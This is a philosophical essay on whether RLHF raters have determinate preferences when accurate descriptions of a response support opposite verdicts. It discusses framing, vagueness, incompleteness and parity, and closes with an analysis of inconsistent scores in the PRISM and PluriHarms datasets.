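A person can also prefer one kind of thing to another in general without preferring it every time. *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle* (Lau) gives the example of someone who prefers coffee to tea but picks tea over an overpriced, watery coffee. Her general preference holds only when other things are equal ("ceteris paribus"), which they aren't here.

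Lau says the same about Agamemnon. Other things being equal, Agamemnon would rather obey Artemis than fail his people, and would rather fail his people than kill his daughter. Both can be true, and he can still rank his two options the same way however he describes them, once he takes everything into account. Invariance applies to that ranking, and Agamemnon hasn't violated it.

This account seems right for many raters too. "I prefer responses that cover both sides" and "I prefer responses that answer the question" are general statements, and hardly anyone would see a contradiction between them. We can't infer from them how a rater who accepts both ranks A against B.

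Lau's approach is harder to apply when a new frame changes someone's mind. Bermúdez imagines two motorists stuck in a snowdrift, each of whom can dig or stay in the warm car. One of them, thinking only of himself, most wants to stay inside while the other digs. Next he prefers that both dig, then that he digs alone, then that nobody digs. But he notices that he ranks shared digging above digging alone partly because it is fairer, and that his first choice is as unfair as digging alone. When he then thinks about what "we" should do, he ranks shared digging first. Bermúdez concludes that the motorist now prefers shared digging under the "we" frame to staying inside while the other digs, and prefers staying inside to shared digging under the "I" frame.

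Lau replies that the motorist hadn't thought hard enough about fairness the first time. When he does, he replaces his old ranking with a new one, so we don't need to say that he holds both. In the same way, a rater who changes from A to B when she notices the missing recommendation should let her second verdict replace her first. She could also change from B to A, if the missing recommendation irritated her and she only later saw how thorough A was.

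### What a preference is for

Eventually Agamemnon has to act, and he can't carry out the sacrifice as an act of obedience while refusing to carry it out as a murder. Dohrn builds an argument on this, proposing that someone doesn't prefer the option she rejected if she acted consciously, deliberately and voluntarily, and wasn't ignorant of anything that would have affected her choice. If Macbeth met these conditions when he killed the king, he didn't prefer to spare him, however much he wished he could.

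Bermúdez thinks Macbeth's remorse is a sign that he had the other preference all along. Dohrn answers that Macbeth might have changed his preference after the murder, or might be feeling a desire that was outweighed. Remorse is consistent with all three explanations, so we can't tell from it which is true.

Bermúdez also holds that preferences are states of mind, which choices needn't reveal. Dohrn accepts this and asks only for some connection between what people prefer and what they deliberately do. In correspondence with Dohrn, Bermúdez suggested that people with quasi-cyclical preferences might not be acting in a fully conscious, deliberate and voluntary way. This would defend the claim that such preferences exist but, as Dohrn says, make them harder to call rational.

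Dohrn admits that the two sides may partly be using the word "preference" differently, and suggests asking which use is more fruitful. For RLHF, there is a good case for the critics' use. Developers collect verdicts to find out which text a model should produce, and if it produces A, the user gets the same text whether A is described as a survey or as a failure to answer. A ranking that puts A above B under one description and below B under the other would not give developers the comparison they want, even if it accurately reflected what the rater thinks.

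### Putting the description into the outcome

The rater's two rankings are consistent with invariance if "A, taken as a survey" and "A, taken as an answer" count as two different outcomes, with B ranked between them. Invariance only requires her to rank the same outcome the same way under every description, so she would not be violating it.

It is sometimes legitimate to divide outcomes like this. Lau gives the case of a project that will succeed only if the person takes it on with the right mindset, such as the belief that her abilities can grow. She is then choosing the project together with a mindset, and her choice of mindset affects the result. The equivalent for response A would be an opening line telling the user that A is a survey and that the decision is hers. She might read A differently with that line and get more out of it, so the rater should take the line into account. But if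 the rater merely thinks of A as a survey, the user gets the same text.

Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, examine how well this strategy works when philosophers use it to protect the principles of rational choice. One of their cases comes from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest offered three slices of cake takes the middle-sized one, but when the largest slice is missing, she takes the smallest. This breaks the basic consistency rule that if you choose something from a set of options, you should still choose it after other options are removed. She has a sensible reason, since it's rude to take the biggest slice. If we describe each slice by its rank among those on offer, the middle slice is "second-largest" in the first case and "largest" in the second, so it is no longer the same option and she hasn't broken the rule.

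Suppose a rater likes detail, but her instructions forbid her to choose the longest response. Given responses of 100, 200 and 300 words, she picks the one with 200. Given only the first two, she picks the one with 100. Her verdicts look inconsistent until we know about the instructions.

In Sen's other example, a person would accept an invitation to tea, but declines when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because she learns something about the host from the second offer. Similarly, a rater may be content with A until she reads B and learns that A could have answered the question with a good reason. In all these cases, something other than the person's way of thinking has changed, such as the set of options or what she knows.

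But without some restriction on when outcomes count as different, we could excuse any inconsistency by splitting one outcome into two. Philosophers have proposed treating outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other, only if the person actually does, or only if they differ in some property that she wants or wants to avoid. Baccelli and Mongin find problems with each proposal. A preference that would make sense of someone's choice may not be the one she has. Asking her may not help, because she may not divide up the outcomes as the theorist does. And the properties she cares about are presumably the reasons for her preferences, so the third test is likely to give the same result as the second.

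If they had to pick one test, they would use the person's actual preferences. That test isn't much use for response A. A rater might well insist that she prefers A as a survey to A as an answer. Under the test, she could then count A as two outcomes, but whether she should is what we were trying to decide.

Baccelli and Mongin think the deeper problem is that people accept redescriptions before anyone has worked them out in full. They illustrate this with a paradox from the economist Maurice Allais, in which a person makes two choices. The first is between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million, where losing either gamble pays nothing. Allais thought it reasonable to take the certain 100 million in the first case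 and the chance of 500 million in the second.

The standard theory ranks gambles by their average utility, which rules out this pair of choices. Let u(100) and u(500) be the utilities of the two prizes, and let the utility of getting nothing be 0. The first choice requires 0.11 × u(100) to be greater than 0.10 × u(500), and the second requires it to be smaller.

A defender of the theory could say that "nothing" is a worse outcome in the first case, because the person will regret having passed up a certain fortune. The two cases of "nothing" are then different outcomes, and the contradiction disappears. But Baccelli and Mongin point out that this is incomplete, because someone who took the certain 100 million could also feel regret if she found out that the gamble would have paid 500 million. Once we include that regret, we can't tell which choice the theory recommends until we know how strong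 each regret is.

The same thing happens with responses. If we relabel A as "a failure to answer", we should also relabel B as "a one-sided argument", which is equally true. When both responses carry all their labels, the rater still has to decide how the good labels compare with the bad ones, which is the problem she had before we relabelled anything.

Baccelli and Mongin also object that redescription protects a principle only trivially. Distinguishing two kinds of nothing makes Allais's choices consistent with the theory, but doesn't explain why anyone would make them. So they propose testing a redescription by developing it with a proper theory of what it mentions, such as regret, and seeing what follows. In the case of Sen's polite guest, the consistency rule survives, but still only trivially. In Allais's case, the theories of regret and disappointment can either preserve the standard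 principle or reproduce his choices, but not both. Redescription does better with Daniel Ellsberg's paradox about gambles with unknown probabilities. They therefore judge each case separately, but believe one usually has to choose in the end between defending the principle and defending the preferences that violate it.

A redescription of A might pass this test if it came with an explanation of which users want a survey and which want an answer. We could then predict that the user with a noon deadline will prefer B and that the one with a month to think will prefer A. But the difference would come from the users' situations, and the rater could consider those without needing two versions of A.

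### A rater who has noticed both descriptions

Our rater knows that A covers both sides, which she likes, and makes no recommendation, which she dislikes. No critic of Bermúdez would call it a mistake to hold both attitudes. But it would be a mistake to record a preference for A just because she was thinking about the coverage, when she knows that the missing recommendation also matters and could have taken it into account.

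Bermúdez's argument would excuse her only if one consideration lost its force when she held both in mind. This might be true of Agamemnon, but it is hard to believe about career advice. People often say things like "very thorough, but I wish it had told me what to do", and they seem to feel the force of both points at once.

Political and moral questions could be closer to Agamemnon's case. Bermúdez imagines someone who prefers "gun safety" to freedom from interference, and freedom from interference to "gun control", while knowing that both phrases refer to the same restrictions on owning guns. If she has taken both ways of thinking seriously, she may find it hard to say what she thinks of a response that recommends the restrictions. But she might be torn between two values without having two preferences. Dohrn reports the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's suggestion that if preferences are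 judgments about which option is better, we should treat people like Macbeth as indifferent, since neither option is better overall.

The critics have good reason to tell the rater to weigh everything before she gives a verdict. Guala requires her to weigh her reasons coherently, and Weisel and Zultan expect her to make an ordinary trade-off, but these requirements don't determine the weights, and neither did the fullest description of A. She may do everything they ask and still not know whether she prefers A or B, and it isn't obvious that she has a preference.

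## If accurate descriptions support opposite verdicts, is there a fact about which response is preferred?

A rater who has weighed everything and still can't choose between A and B might have a preference that she hasn't found, or there might be nothing to find. The argument that there is nothing to find goes like this:

1. "Sets out both sides" and "does not answer the question" are both admissible descriptions of A.
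2. "Sets out both sides" supports ranking A above B, and "does not answer the question" supports ranking A below B.
3. Nothing makes either of them the description to judge by.
4. The rater has no all-things-considered preference that would settle the matter.
5. Therefore there is no fact about whether she prefers A to B.

The first premise holds for a criterion such as "which response would do more to help this user decide well?", but not for "which response tells the user what to do?", because A's coverage is irrelevant to the second question.

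Accurate descriptions can support opposite verdicts in the sense that A's coverage is a reason to rank it above B and its lack of a recommendation is a reason to rank it below. Hardly anyone would dispute this, and the argument requires nothing stronger. Bermúdez would go further and say that the rater ranks the whole of A both above and below B, but his critics disagree.

The third premise, that nothing makes one description the right one to judge by, is harder to accept, because the fullest admissible description is a good candidate. But even that description doesn't settle how to weigh the features it lists, so a defender can drop the premise without weakening the argument much.

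The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that the rater has no all-things-considered preference. Her not knowing what she prefers is only weak evidence for that claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three ways in which preferences can be incomplete. Sometimes a person hasn't thought enough, and there is exactly one ranking she could arrive at. Sometimes she could arrive at any of several, and nothing determines which. And sometimes she can't arrive at one, as may happen if she has to choose between the destruction of the pyramids of Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. If the rater just needs to think longer, she may well have a preference already.

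Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. If the rater has no all-things-considered preference, it seems false that she prefers A, and that is a fact about her. There would be no fact only if it were unsettled whether she has the preference, as it can be unsettled whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

### How much each feature counts

Suppose a rater values A at +2 when she thinks of it as setting out both sides, and at −1 when she thinks of it as not answering the question. She values B at 0 in both cases. She then prefers A under the first description and B under the second.

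The two responses are not tied, as a small improvement to B shows. Suppose someone adds a useful figure about the start-up's funding, which raises B's value from 0 to 0.5. The rater clearly prefers the improved B to the original. If she had valued A and the original B equally, she would have to prefer the improved B to A as well. But A is still better under one description (2 against 0.5) and worse under the other (−1 against 0.5).

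The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed this kind of test in 1986. In their 2022 collection *Value Incommensurability*, Andersson and Herlitz call the small-improvement argument the most influential argument now for the view that one thing can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another. In their example, if neither a week in Iceland nor a week in Seoul seems better, a slightly nicer meal on the flight to Reykjavik won't make Iceland seem better.

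The test is evidence against a tie between A and B, but not for any particular alternative. The rater could have a definite ranking that she doesn't know about, or it could be vague which of them she ranks higher.

To go further, we need to know how she combines the two features. Let w be the weight she gives to A's coverage, and 1 − w the weight she gives to its failure to answer. Then A is worth

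2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1

to her, and she prefers A to the original B if w is greater than 1/3. If w is 0.5, for example, A is worth 0.5, so she prefers A to the original B and is indifferent between A and the improved one. She may still record a verdict for B if she happens to be thinking about the missing recommendation, but that verdict misreports a determinate preference.

Now suppose that everything true of her, including all her past verdicts and what she would say on reflection, settles only that w lies between 0.2 and 0.6. Then A is worth somewhere between −0.4 and 0.8. Some of these weights put A above B and others put it below, so nothing true of her settles which she prefers. The same goes for A and the improved B. But some comparisons are still settled, because on every weight in the range A is worth less than a response worth 1 and more than one worth −0.5.

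Whether real raters are like this is partly an empirical question. If a rater trades a recommendation for better coverage at about the same rate across dozens of comparisons, we have good reason to think she has a fairly exact weight, but not if the rate varies with whatever she noticed first. The formula also assumes that the values of the two features add together, which they may not.

### A preference that nobody can find

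Epistemicists hold that a vague question has a correct answer that we cannot know. On this view, our rater's weight might be exactly 0.41, in which case A is worth 0.23 and she prefers it to B. If it is exactly 0.32, A is worth −0.04 and she prefers B. "The rater prefers A" is therefore either true or false, even if no one, including her, could ever find out which.

The main argument that there is such a fact is simple. *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, a philosophy paper about whether vagueness is possible, attributes it to Timothy Williamson. Applied to our rater, the argument is that either she prefers A or she doesn't. If she does, it is a fact that she does, and if she doesn't, it is a fact that she doesn't. So there is a fact either way. This reasoning doesn't depend on anything about raters or preferences, so if it works at all, it works for every question.

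The dissertation *On the Possibility of Indeterminacy* (2003) defends a similar argument. Suppose it is unsettled whether a man called Jud is bald. Then it is neither true that he is bald nor true that he isn't. But if he were bald, it would be true that he is, so he isn't bald. By the same reasoning, it's not the case that he isn't bald, which is a contradiction.

*Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* nevertheless calls epistemicism "beyond belief", because it blurs the difference between facts we can't check and questions that have no answer. That difference matters in science. Lorentz and Einstein agreed that nobody could verify whether two distant events were absolutely simultaneous, but they disagreed about whether there was a fact to verify. The interior of a black hole presumably has details that we can never observe. It is hard to believe that the boundary between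 the rich and everyone else similarly has an exact location that we can never discover.

It also seems hard to believe that a rater's weight could be exactly 0.41. If we already knew all her thoughts and everything she would do, it is hard to see what further fact could make the weight 0.41 and not 0.32. But many hidden preferences are more ordinary and easy to believe in. Suppose she would settle on A after ten minutes' thought, whichever description she started from. Then she probably preferred A all along, or at least already had whatever makes a person prefer it. If her conclusion depends on which description she started from, she hasn't uncovered an existing preference by thinking.

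### True on every weighting

The word "heavier", as people used it before Newton, may be a better model for the rater. *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* points out that people then did not distinguish mass from weight, which are almost perfectly proportional at the surface of the earth. A three-kilogram rock on the moon has more mass than a one-kilogram rock on the earth but weighs about half as much. Nothing in how people used "heavier" in 1600 settles whether the rock on the moon is heavier in their sense. But a rock with both more mass and more weight than another was certainly heavier in that sense.

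"Prefers" could be similar. A person who prefers one response to another would usually choose it whichever of its features she was thinking about, so we have never needed to decide which of these choices makes it true that she prefers it. With A and B, her choice changes depending on which features she is thinking about.

According to supervaluationism, a vague statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. If we treat each acceptable description as a way of making "the rater prefers A to B" precise, the statement is neither true nor false, because the rater prefers A under one description and B under the other.

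We get the same result for A and B if we use the weights from 0.2 to 0.6, but the two versions can disagree in other cases. A response worth 1 to the rater beats A on every weight in that range, but loses to A if she considers only coverage, which makes A worth 2. The weights are the better choice because each gives a view of the whole response, while a rater who considers only coverage leaves out something she herself thinks matters.

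Supervaluationists can also answer Williamson's argument. "She prefers A or she doesn't" is true on every weight, so it is true. But neither half is true on every weight, so we can't infer from "she does or she doesn't" that "it is a fact that she does or a fact that she doesn't".

However, the theory makes "the rater has a precise weight" true, because it is true on every candidate weight in the range. Yet we introduced the range because she doesn't have a precise weight. Schwarz makes this kind of objection about language in *Indeterminacy of representation and representation of indeterminacy*. Every way of making English fully precise would give Mount Everest an exact edge, yet a person who says in ordinary English that the mountain has one is wrong. He thinks we should represent something indeterminate by the whole set of candidates and not extract a single answer from it, whether by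 supervaluation or by averaging.

Averaging the weights 0.2 and 0.6 would be particularly misleading here. The average, 0.4, gives A a value of 0.2 and implies that the rater mildly prefers A. Someone whose weight really is 0.4 would reliably choose A over the original B and the improved B over A, but our rater might not reliably do either.

### Preferring A under a description

Perhaps "the rater prefers A to B" is incomplete, like "the post office is on the left". Two people facing each other can disagree about which side it is on without either being wrong, because left and right depend on which way a person is facing. Similarly, the rater might prefer A relative to the description "sets out both sides" and B relative to "does not answer the question", with no further question about which she prefers. *On the Possibility of Indeterminacy* treats such hidden relativity as one reason a question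 can seem to have no answer when it has several.

Comparisons often leave something out. Andersson and Herlitz note that it makes little sense to say that Paris is better than Slough without saying what for, such as a romantic weekend. Ruth Chang, whose work they draw on, calls the missing part a "covering consideration". In RLHF, the rater has to say which response is more helpful, so helpfulness is the covering consideration. The relativist therefore has to claim that, even with this criterion fixed, the comparison is incomplete until a description is also specified.

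This account works fairly well for a rater who has one feature in mind, but much less well once she has noticed both. Her preference relative to the description "sets out both sides but doesn't answer the question" depends on how she weighs the two features. If she has a settled way of weighing them, she has an ordinary preference and we don't need relativism. If she doesn't, relativism still leaves open how the features should be weighed.

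### No preference, or none until someone asks

On the view that the rater's preference is incomplete, it is a determinate fact that she prefers neither A nor B and isn't indifferent between them. "The rater prefers A" is false on this view, and a form that requires her to pick one will record a preference she doesn't have.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes this complaint about the data used to align AI systems, which generally don't let people say that two options are incomparable. It adds that forcing people to choose can make a fully rational person look less than rational. Our rater could pick A today and B tomorrow because she had to pick something, and a developer who assumed that she had a preference would treat one of the two verdicts as an error. A button for ties wouldn't solve this, because she doesn't think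 A and B are equally good either. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) makes a related distinction for ratings of single texts between the one label a rater picks when she has to choose and the set of labels she would accept.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) doubts that more data would help. Someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona may have had no preference between them, and an AI system can't tell this from the choice. With enough data, it could learn to reproduce how people respond to hard choices, but that is different from learning what they value.

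The fifth account is that asking the question creates the preference. Ghafouri and colleagues list this among the ways verdicts can mislead, since people may construct a preference on the spot from cues around them. "The rater prefers A" may then be false when she opens the page and true two minutes later. By then it may be a genuine preference, which she would defend and act on. But if she would have formed the opposite preference had she noticed the missing recommendation first, her preference is little evidence of what she valued beforehand.

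An observer can easily miss the difference between finding a preference and making one. Someone who doesn't know which of three answers is right wants that found out, but if all three would be acceptable to her, she forms a preference by picking one, and she may care a lot about who picks and how. An AI system that treats every gap in its knowledge of her as a fact to be discovered could do well on simple questions and still settle the others in ways she would object to.

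Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that these preferences can be incomplete because people don't always put different values on a common scale. Using a reward function presupposes that they always have. They therefore think that learning rewards from people is unsuitable except for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. They suggest representing preferences in ways that allow gaps, such as giving each option several separate scores or a range of scores.

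In our example, that would mean recording A as +2 for coverage and −1 for answering, and not adding the scores until someone has a reason to. This is more accurate for a rater who has no set way of weighing coverage against answering, but it would lose information about a rater who does.

It is hard to tell an incomplete preference from a vague one. The small-improvement test gives the same result for both, and a long record of verdicts may too. The rater's reaction as B improves might help distinguish them. If her preference is vague, each improvement should make her more inclined towards B, because fewer of the acceptable weights favour A. If her preference is incomplete and the gap has sharp edges, there is no reason to expect this. But people's preferences rarely have sharp edges, so a rater with a gap probably also has a vague region around it.

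### Keeping only what no frame reverses

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) avoid the question of what people really prefer. They treat a person's choices as a guide to her welfare in their own right, rather than as evidence of an underlying preference. This is difficult because the same person may choose differently from the same options depending on the order of a list, a number someone has just mentioned, or the time of day. Bernheim and Rangel call such circumstances "ancillary conditions", which can affect what a person chooses but aren't part of what she gets.

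They solve this by keeping only the rankings that hold in every relevant circumstance. They write xP\*y, and say that x is "unambiguously chosen over" y, if the person never chooses y when x is available.

Suppose our rater makes one set of choices while thinking about coverage and another while thinking about whether the response answers the question. She never chooses the original B when the improved B is available, so the relation ranks the improved B above the original. But she chooses A over the original B in one frame and the original B over A in the other, so the relation doesn't rank those two. It doesn't rank A against the improved B either. The small-improvement test produced the same pattern, which means "unranked" can't be read as "equally good".

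Bernheim and Rangel prove that P\* has no cycles, provided that the relevant situations include every finite set of options and the person always chooses something. So if she unambiguously chooses x over y and y over z, she never unambiguously chooses z over x, though she may leave x and z unranked. They also prove that P\* draws more distinctions than any other relation that never overrules a choice. Any option she would pick from a set in some relevant circumstance counts as a best option in that set, because she doesn't unambiguously choose any other option over it. By this standard, A and B are both best when they are the only two responses available.

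In simple cases, we can treat each frame as a separate "self" with its own scores. The self that cares about coverage scores A at 2 and B at 0, and the self that wants an answer scores A at −1 and B at 0. P\* then ranks one response above another only if every self does. This standard is so demanding that a response worth 1 to both selves is unranked against A, although we saw that it beats A at every weight from 0.2 to 0.6.

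Bernheim and Rangel allow for this by letting the analyst leave out choices that are a poor guide to welfare, such as those a person made while confused. A developer could leave out verdicts from raters who had noticed only one of A's features. If the remaining verdicts agreed, P\* would rank A and B. If they still conflicted, she would know that inattention wasn't the cause.

They also separate the thing chosen from the circumstances of choosing it, by supposing that someone else makes the choice on the person's behalf. A red car is still red, so its colour belongs to the car, but "chosen by her at noon" no longer applies, so the timing belongs to the choice. Similarly, if a developer picks the response in place of the rater, A still lacks a recommendation, but the rater's thinking about that lack is no longer part of the choice. The two descriptions therefore report features of A, and the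 frame is only which of them the rater has in mind.

P\* contains the rankings a developer can rely on without knowing which response the rater prefers. It contains no ranking of A and B, and it doesn't show whether the rater prefers A.

### Is there a fact about which response is better?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI assistant with the standards of a good assistant rather than with anyone's preferences. A developer who took this advice would ask whether A is better by those standards instead of whether the rater prefers it. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* replies that such standards can conflict in the same way. For example, a good assistant should make sure the user hasn't overlooked anything and should also answer her question.

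The argument for indeterminacy changes a little when the question is which response is better, rather than which one the rater prefers. Both descriptions are still admissible, and they even more clearly support opposite verdicts, since coverage makes a response better in one way and a recommendation makes it better in another. But there is more room for a hidden fact to settle the question, because so much depends on the user. If she tends to put off decisions, a survey may harm her, whether or not the rater knows it. The argument now needs the claim that no weighting of coverage against recommendation is correct, even given all the facts about this user, instead of the claim that the rater has no preference.

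If accurate descriptions support opposite verdicts on responses A and B, the two may be "on a par". In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) argues that this is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. In her view, those three are enough for comparing lengths and weights but not things whose value differs in kind, such as a career in banking and one in interior design. If A and B are on a par, it is determinately true that neither is better.

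Her argument that such things are comparable starts with a novelist and a poet who don't seem equally good, though neither seems better than the other. If we keep making the novelist slightly worse, he eventually becomes clearly worse than the poet, and the two are then comparable. But a single small change surely can't make two comparable people incomparable, so if we reverse the changes one at a time, the original novelist must be comparable to the poet too. We could do the same with A by removing one consideration at a time until only "It depends" is left, which is clearly worse than B.

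But an argument like Chang's would also prove that one grain of sand is a heap, since removing a single grain surely can't stop a heap from being one. Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that Chang's argument works only by exploiting the vagueness of "is comparable with". Chang denies that the phrase is vague in this way.

John Broome defends the main rival view in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection. He thinks that when neither option is better and they aren't equal, it is always vague which is better. He once argued for this from a general "collapsing principle". If it is definitely false that A is better than B, but not definitely false that B is better than A, then B seems to have the advantage and should definitely be better. The principle would leave no room for parity once there is any vagueness. But Broome now accepts a counterexample from Elson, who prefers to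 holiday in large countries. Ireland is definitely not large and France is borderline, so Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, and it isn't definitely false that France is better. Yet France isn't definitely better, because it isn't definitely large.

Broome relies mainly on a puzzle about successive choices. During the Second World War, a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's had to decide whether to stay in France with his mother or try to join the Free French in Britain. Suppose he turns down a fairly safe passage to Britain one day and accepts a more dangerous one the next. Neither choice looks wrong, but he ends up with a worse option than the one he turned down.

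Our rater can do the same thing. On Monday she picks A over the improved B, and on Tuesday she picks the original B over A. Monday's verdict is right only if w is greater than 1/2, and Tuesday's only if w is less than 1/3, so no weight makes both right. On Broome's view, she has definitely made a mistake, although there may be no fact about which verdict was the mistake. If A were on a par with both versions of B, each verdict would be acceptable, and it would be hard to find anything wrong with the pair.

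Chang thinks that people are free to make such choices. In her chapter of the collection, someone picks interior design over banking and later switches to a banking job without the bonus that the first banking job offered. Chang says this can be rational, because hard choices let people decide what matters to them and change direction, even if they lose something by it. That is plausible for careers but much less so for ratings, since a rater comparing two pieces of advice for a stranger isn't shaping her own life. The rater's two verdicts, together with her clear preference for the improved B over the original, also form a cycle that no set of scores can fit. Broome's view seems better here.

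Chang has a stronger objection to vagueness. If it is vague whether a man is bald, we can draw the line wherever we like, and that settles the matter. But if a developer announced that coverage has a weight of 0.5, nobody would think this had made A more helpful than B, and the question would stay open even if little depended on it. In Chang's example, a teacher who has to say which of two children's finger paintings is more beautiful can't settle it by declaring a winner. She also points out that people who disagree about justice often disagree about how to trade off its parts, and that they are then arguing about justice, not about the boundaries of a word.

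People can argue about how much a missing recommendation matters to someone with a job offer, and some of their arguments will be good. Broome could accept this. Good arguments might narrow the range of weights from 0.2–0.6 to 0.3–0.5, leaving vagueness only where they don't settle the weight. But A would still be worth between −0.1 and 0.5, so it would still be vague whether A is better than the original B.

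A range of weights represents Broome's view, not Chang's. Chang proves in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that we can't represent things on a par by assigning each an interval of values. Someone who believes in parity has to say that A's value isn't a number between −0.4 and 0.8, even an unsettled one.

According to the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, one thing is better than another if a person ought to prefer it, and two things are on a par if it is reasonable to prefer either. A rater can therefore have a determinate preference between two responses even when neither is better. Ann might settle on a weight of 0.5, which makes A worth 0.5 to her, and Ben on 0.25, which makes it worth −0.25 to him. Ann then determinately prefers A to the original B, and Ben determinately prefers B. If both weights are reasonable, neither rater is mistaken, and a developer who asks more raters will learn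 how many people prefer A, but not which response is better.

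## How often do raters' verdicts change with the description?

If a rater has no settled way of weighing coverage against a missing recommendation, her verdict on A and B should sometimes change depending on which of those two features she is thinking about. To check this, we need more than one verdict from the same person on the same response. Few rating datasets contain repeated verdicts of this kind, but Ghafouri and colleagues found two that come close.

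### The data

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models, often about controversial subjects. Participants sent an opening message to up to four models and scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't display it. They then continued the conversation with the model they liked best, which gave two answers to each further message, and they scored both the same way. They had no guidelines for what made an answer good.

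For the second dataset, described in *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to score the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0, for a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, for a question about how to traffic children. These people scored only what a user types, not an AI's response. Li and colleagues chose prompts partly because they don't depend on any particular model, and partly because each person can score more prompts than responses.

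To find comparable items, Ghafouri and colleagues used a program to convert each prompt into a list of numbers and score how similar two lists were, with 1 meaning identical. They set the similarity threshold at 0.90 for PRISM and lowered it to 0.70 for PluriHarms because nobody in that dataset had scored the same prompt twice. They called two scores from one person inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the differences between a person's own scores. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

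The PRISM figure is too high for our purposes because raters usually scored several answers to one prompt, and scoring different answers differently isn't inconsistent. When the researchers kept only pairs with identical prompts and identical responses, the 136 cases fell to 65. They also report that the median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to 56% of her similar pairs, but different answers to the same prompt probably inflate that figure too.

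### Identical exchanges with different scores

The researchers then required the same model as well, which left 44 cases where one person had given the same exchange scores between 15 and 90 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. They read each case and sorted it into one of four groups:

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A greeting and an offer of help in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
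| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to be cooperative or not to look ignorant. The term comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same policy question when asked months apart. Constructed preferences are ones that people form while answering. For these, Ghafouri and colleagues draw on John Zaller's account of public opinion, in which a person has many considerations and answers from whichever happen to be prominent. If "sets out both sides" and "does not answer the question" are two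 such considerations, Zaller's account predicts that verdicts on A will vary.

The Kanye West case, the role-model example mentioned earlier, is most like response A. The model said it had no strong opinion, and that judging someone's character means looking carefully at what they say and do over time. Ghafouri and colleagues guess that the rater saw this once as balanced and once as evasive, which is plausible, but she didn't say so. After each conversation, PRISM asked people how much certain features, including whether it "summarised multiple viewpoints", had mattered in choosing their favourite opening answer. But people answered only once per conversation, so this can't explain two different scores for one text.

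The other 13 constructed preferences depend on similar guesses. In one, a user talking about slavery asked whether the model wanted to change the topic, and it said yes. The rater gave that reply scores of 90 and 59. The researchers note that she could have seen it as tactful or as avoiding an important discussion. They put cases in this group largely because they could think of two legitimate ways to judge the response, so the 14 cases show that some real responses have rival descriptions, but not that the raters switched between them.

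All 18 cases involving greetings and other small talk were classified as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative tasks were. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that the four groups are meaningful, but they had used the type of content to assign cases to groups, so the pattern can't confirm the classification. They also acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could produce exactly the same scores.

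Ghafouri and colleagues treat the repeated scores as coming from separate occasions, but some probably don't. One rater gave 100 and 50 to a reply that began "You're welcome!" and mentioned the tips it had given her on investing her money. That reply makes sense only at one point in one conversation. Since the chosen model answered each later message twice, it probably produced the same text both times, and she scored the two copies together. She is unlikely to have judged one copy helpful and the other unhelpful if she saw that they were identical. More likely she assumed that they differed, or was careless with one of the sliders. The two scores for the Kanye West answer could have come about in the same way. The three scores for "Hello" can't all have come from one screen, because no screen in PRISM showed three answers from one model.

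We also can't work out from the 44 cases how often raters score the same exchange inconsistently, because the researchers selected only cases in which someone's scores for it were at least 15 points apart.

### Two wordings of one request

In PluriHarms, seven pairs of prompts passed the similarity threshold. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of them to be the same request in different words. For these three, they had 281 pairs of scores, with both scores in each pair given by the same person. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases, 16 to 30 points apart in 12.5%, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%.

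In the most extreme case, one person gave a score of 100 to one prompt about a nuclear reactor and 0 to another. The first prompt asks for steps to "manually override boron control systems" to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms. The second asks for a plan to get the most power from a reactor by manipulating boron levels while suppressing its automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues say she responded to the wording rather than the meaning.

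But the two prompts differ in meaning. Ignoring an alarm leaves the shutdown system working, while suppressing the shutdown disables that system. The second prompt also includes a purpose that an ordinary engineer might have, more power. These differences could justify some gap in scores, but not one of 100 points. On average, people scored the first prompt 79.6 and the second 64.7.

The way Li and colleagues produced their prompts makes it even less likely that the two reactor prompts are equivalent. They had a language model write a version of each starting prompt at each of 11 levels of harm, from benign to extreme, and kept at most two versions of each. If the reactor prompts came from the same starting prompt, as their similarity suggests, the model was supposed to make one more harmful than the other, and people who scored them differently may have noticed that intended difference in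 harm.

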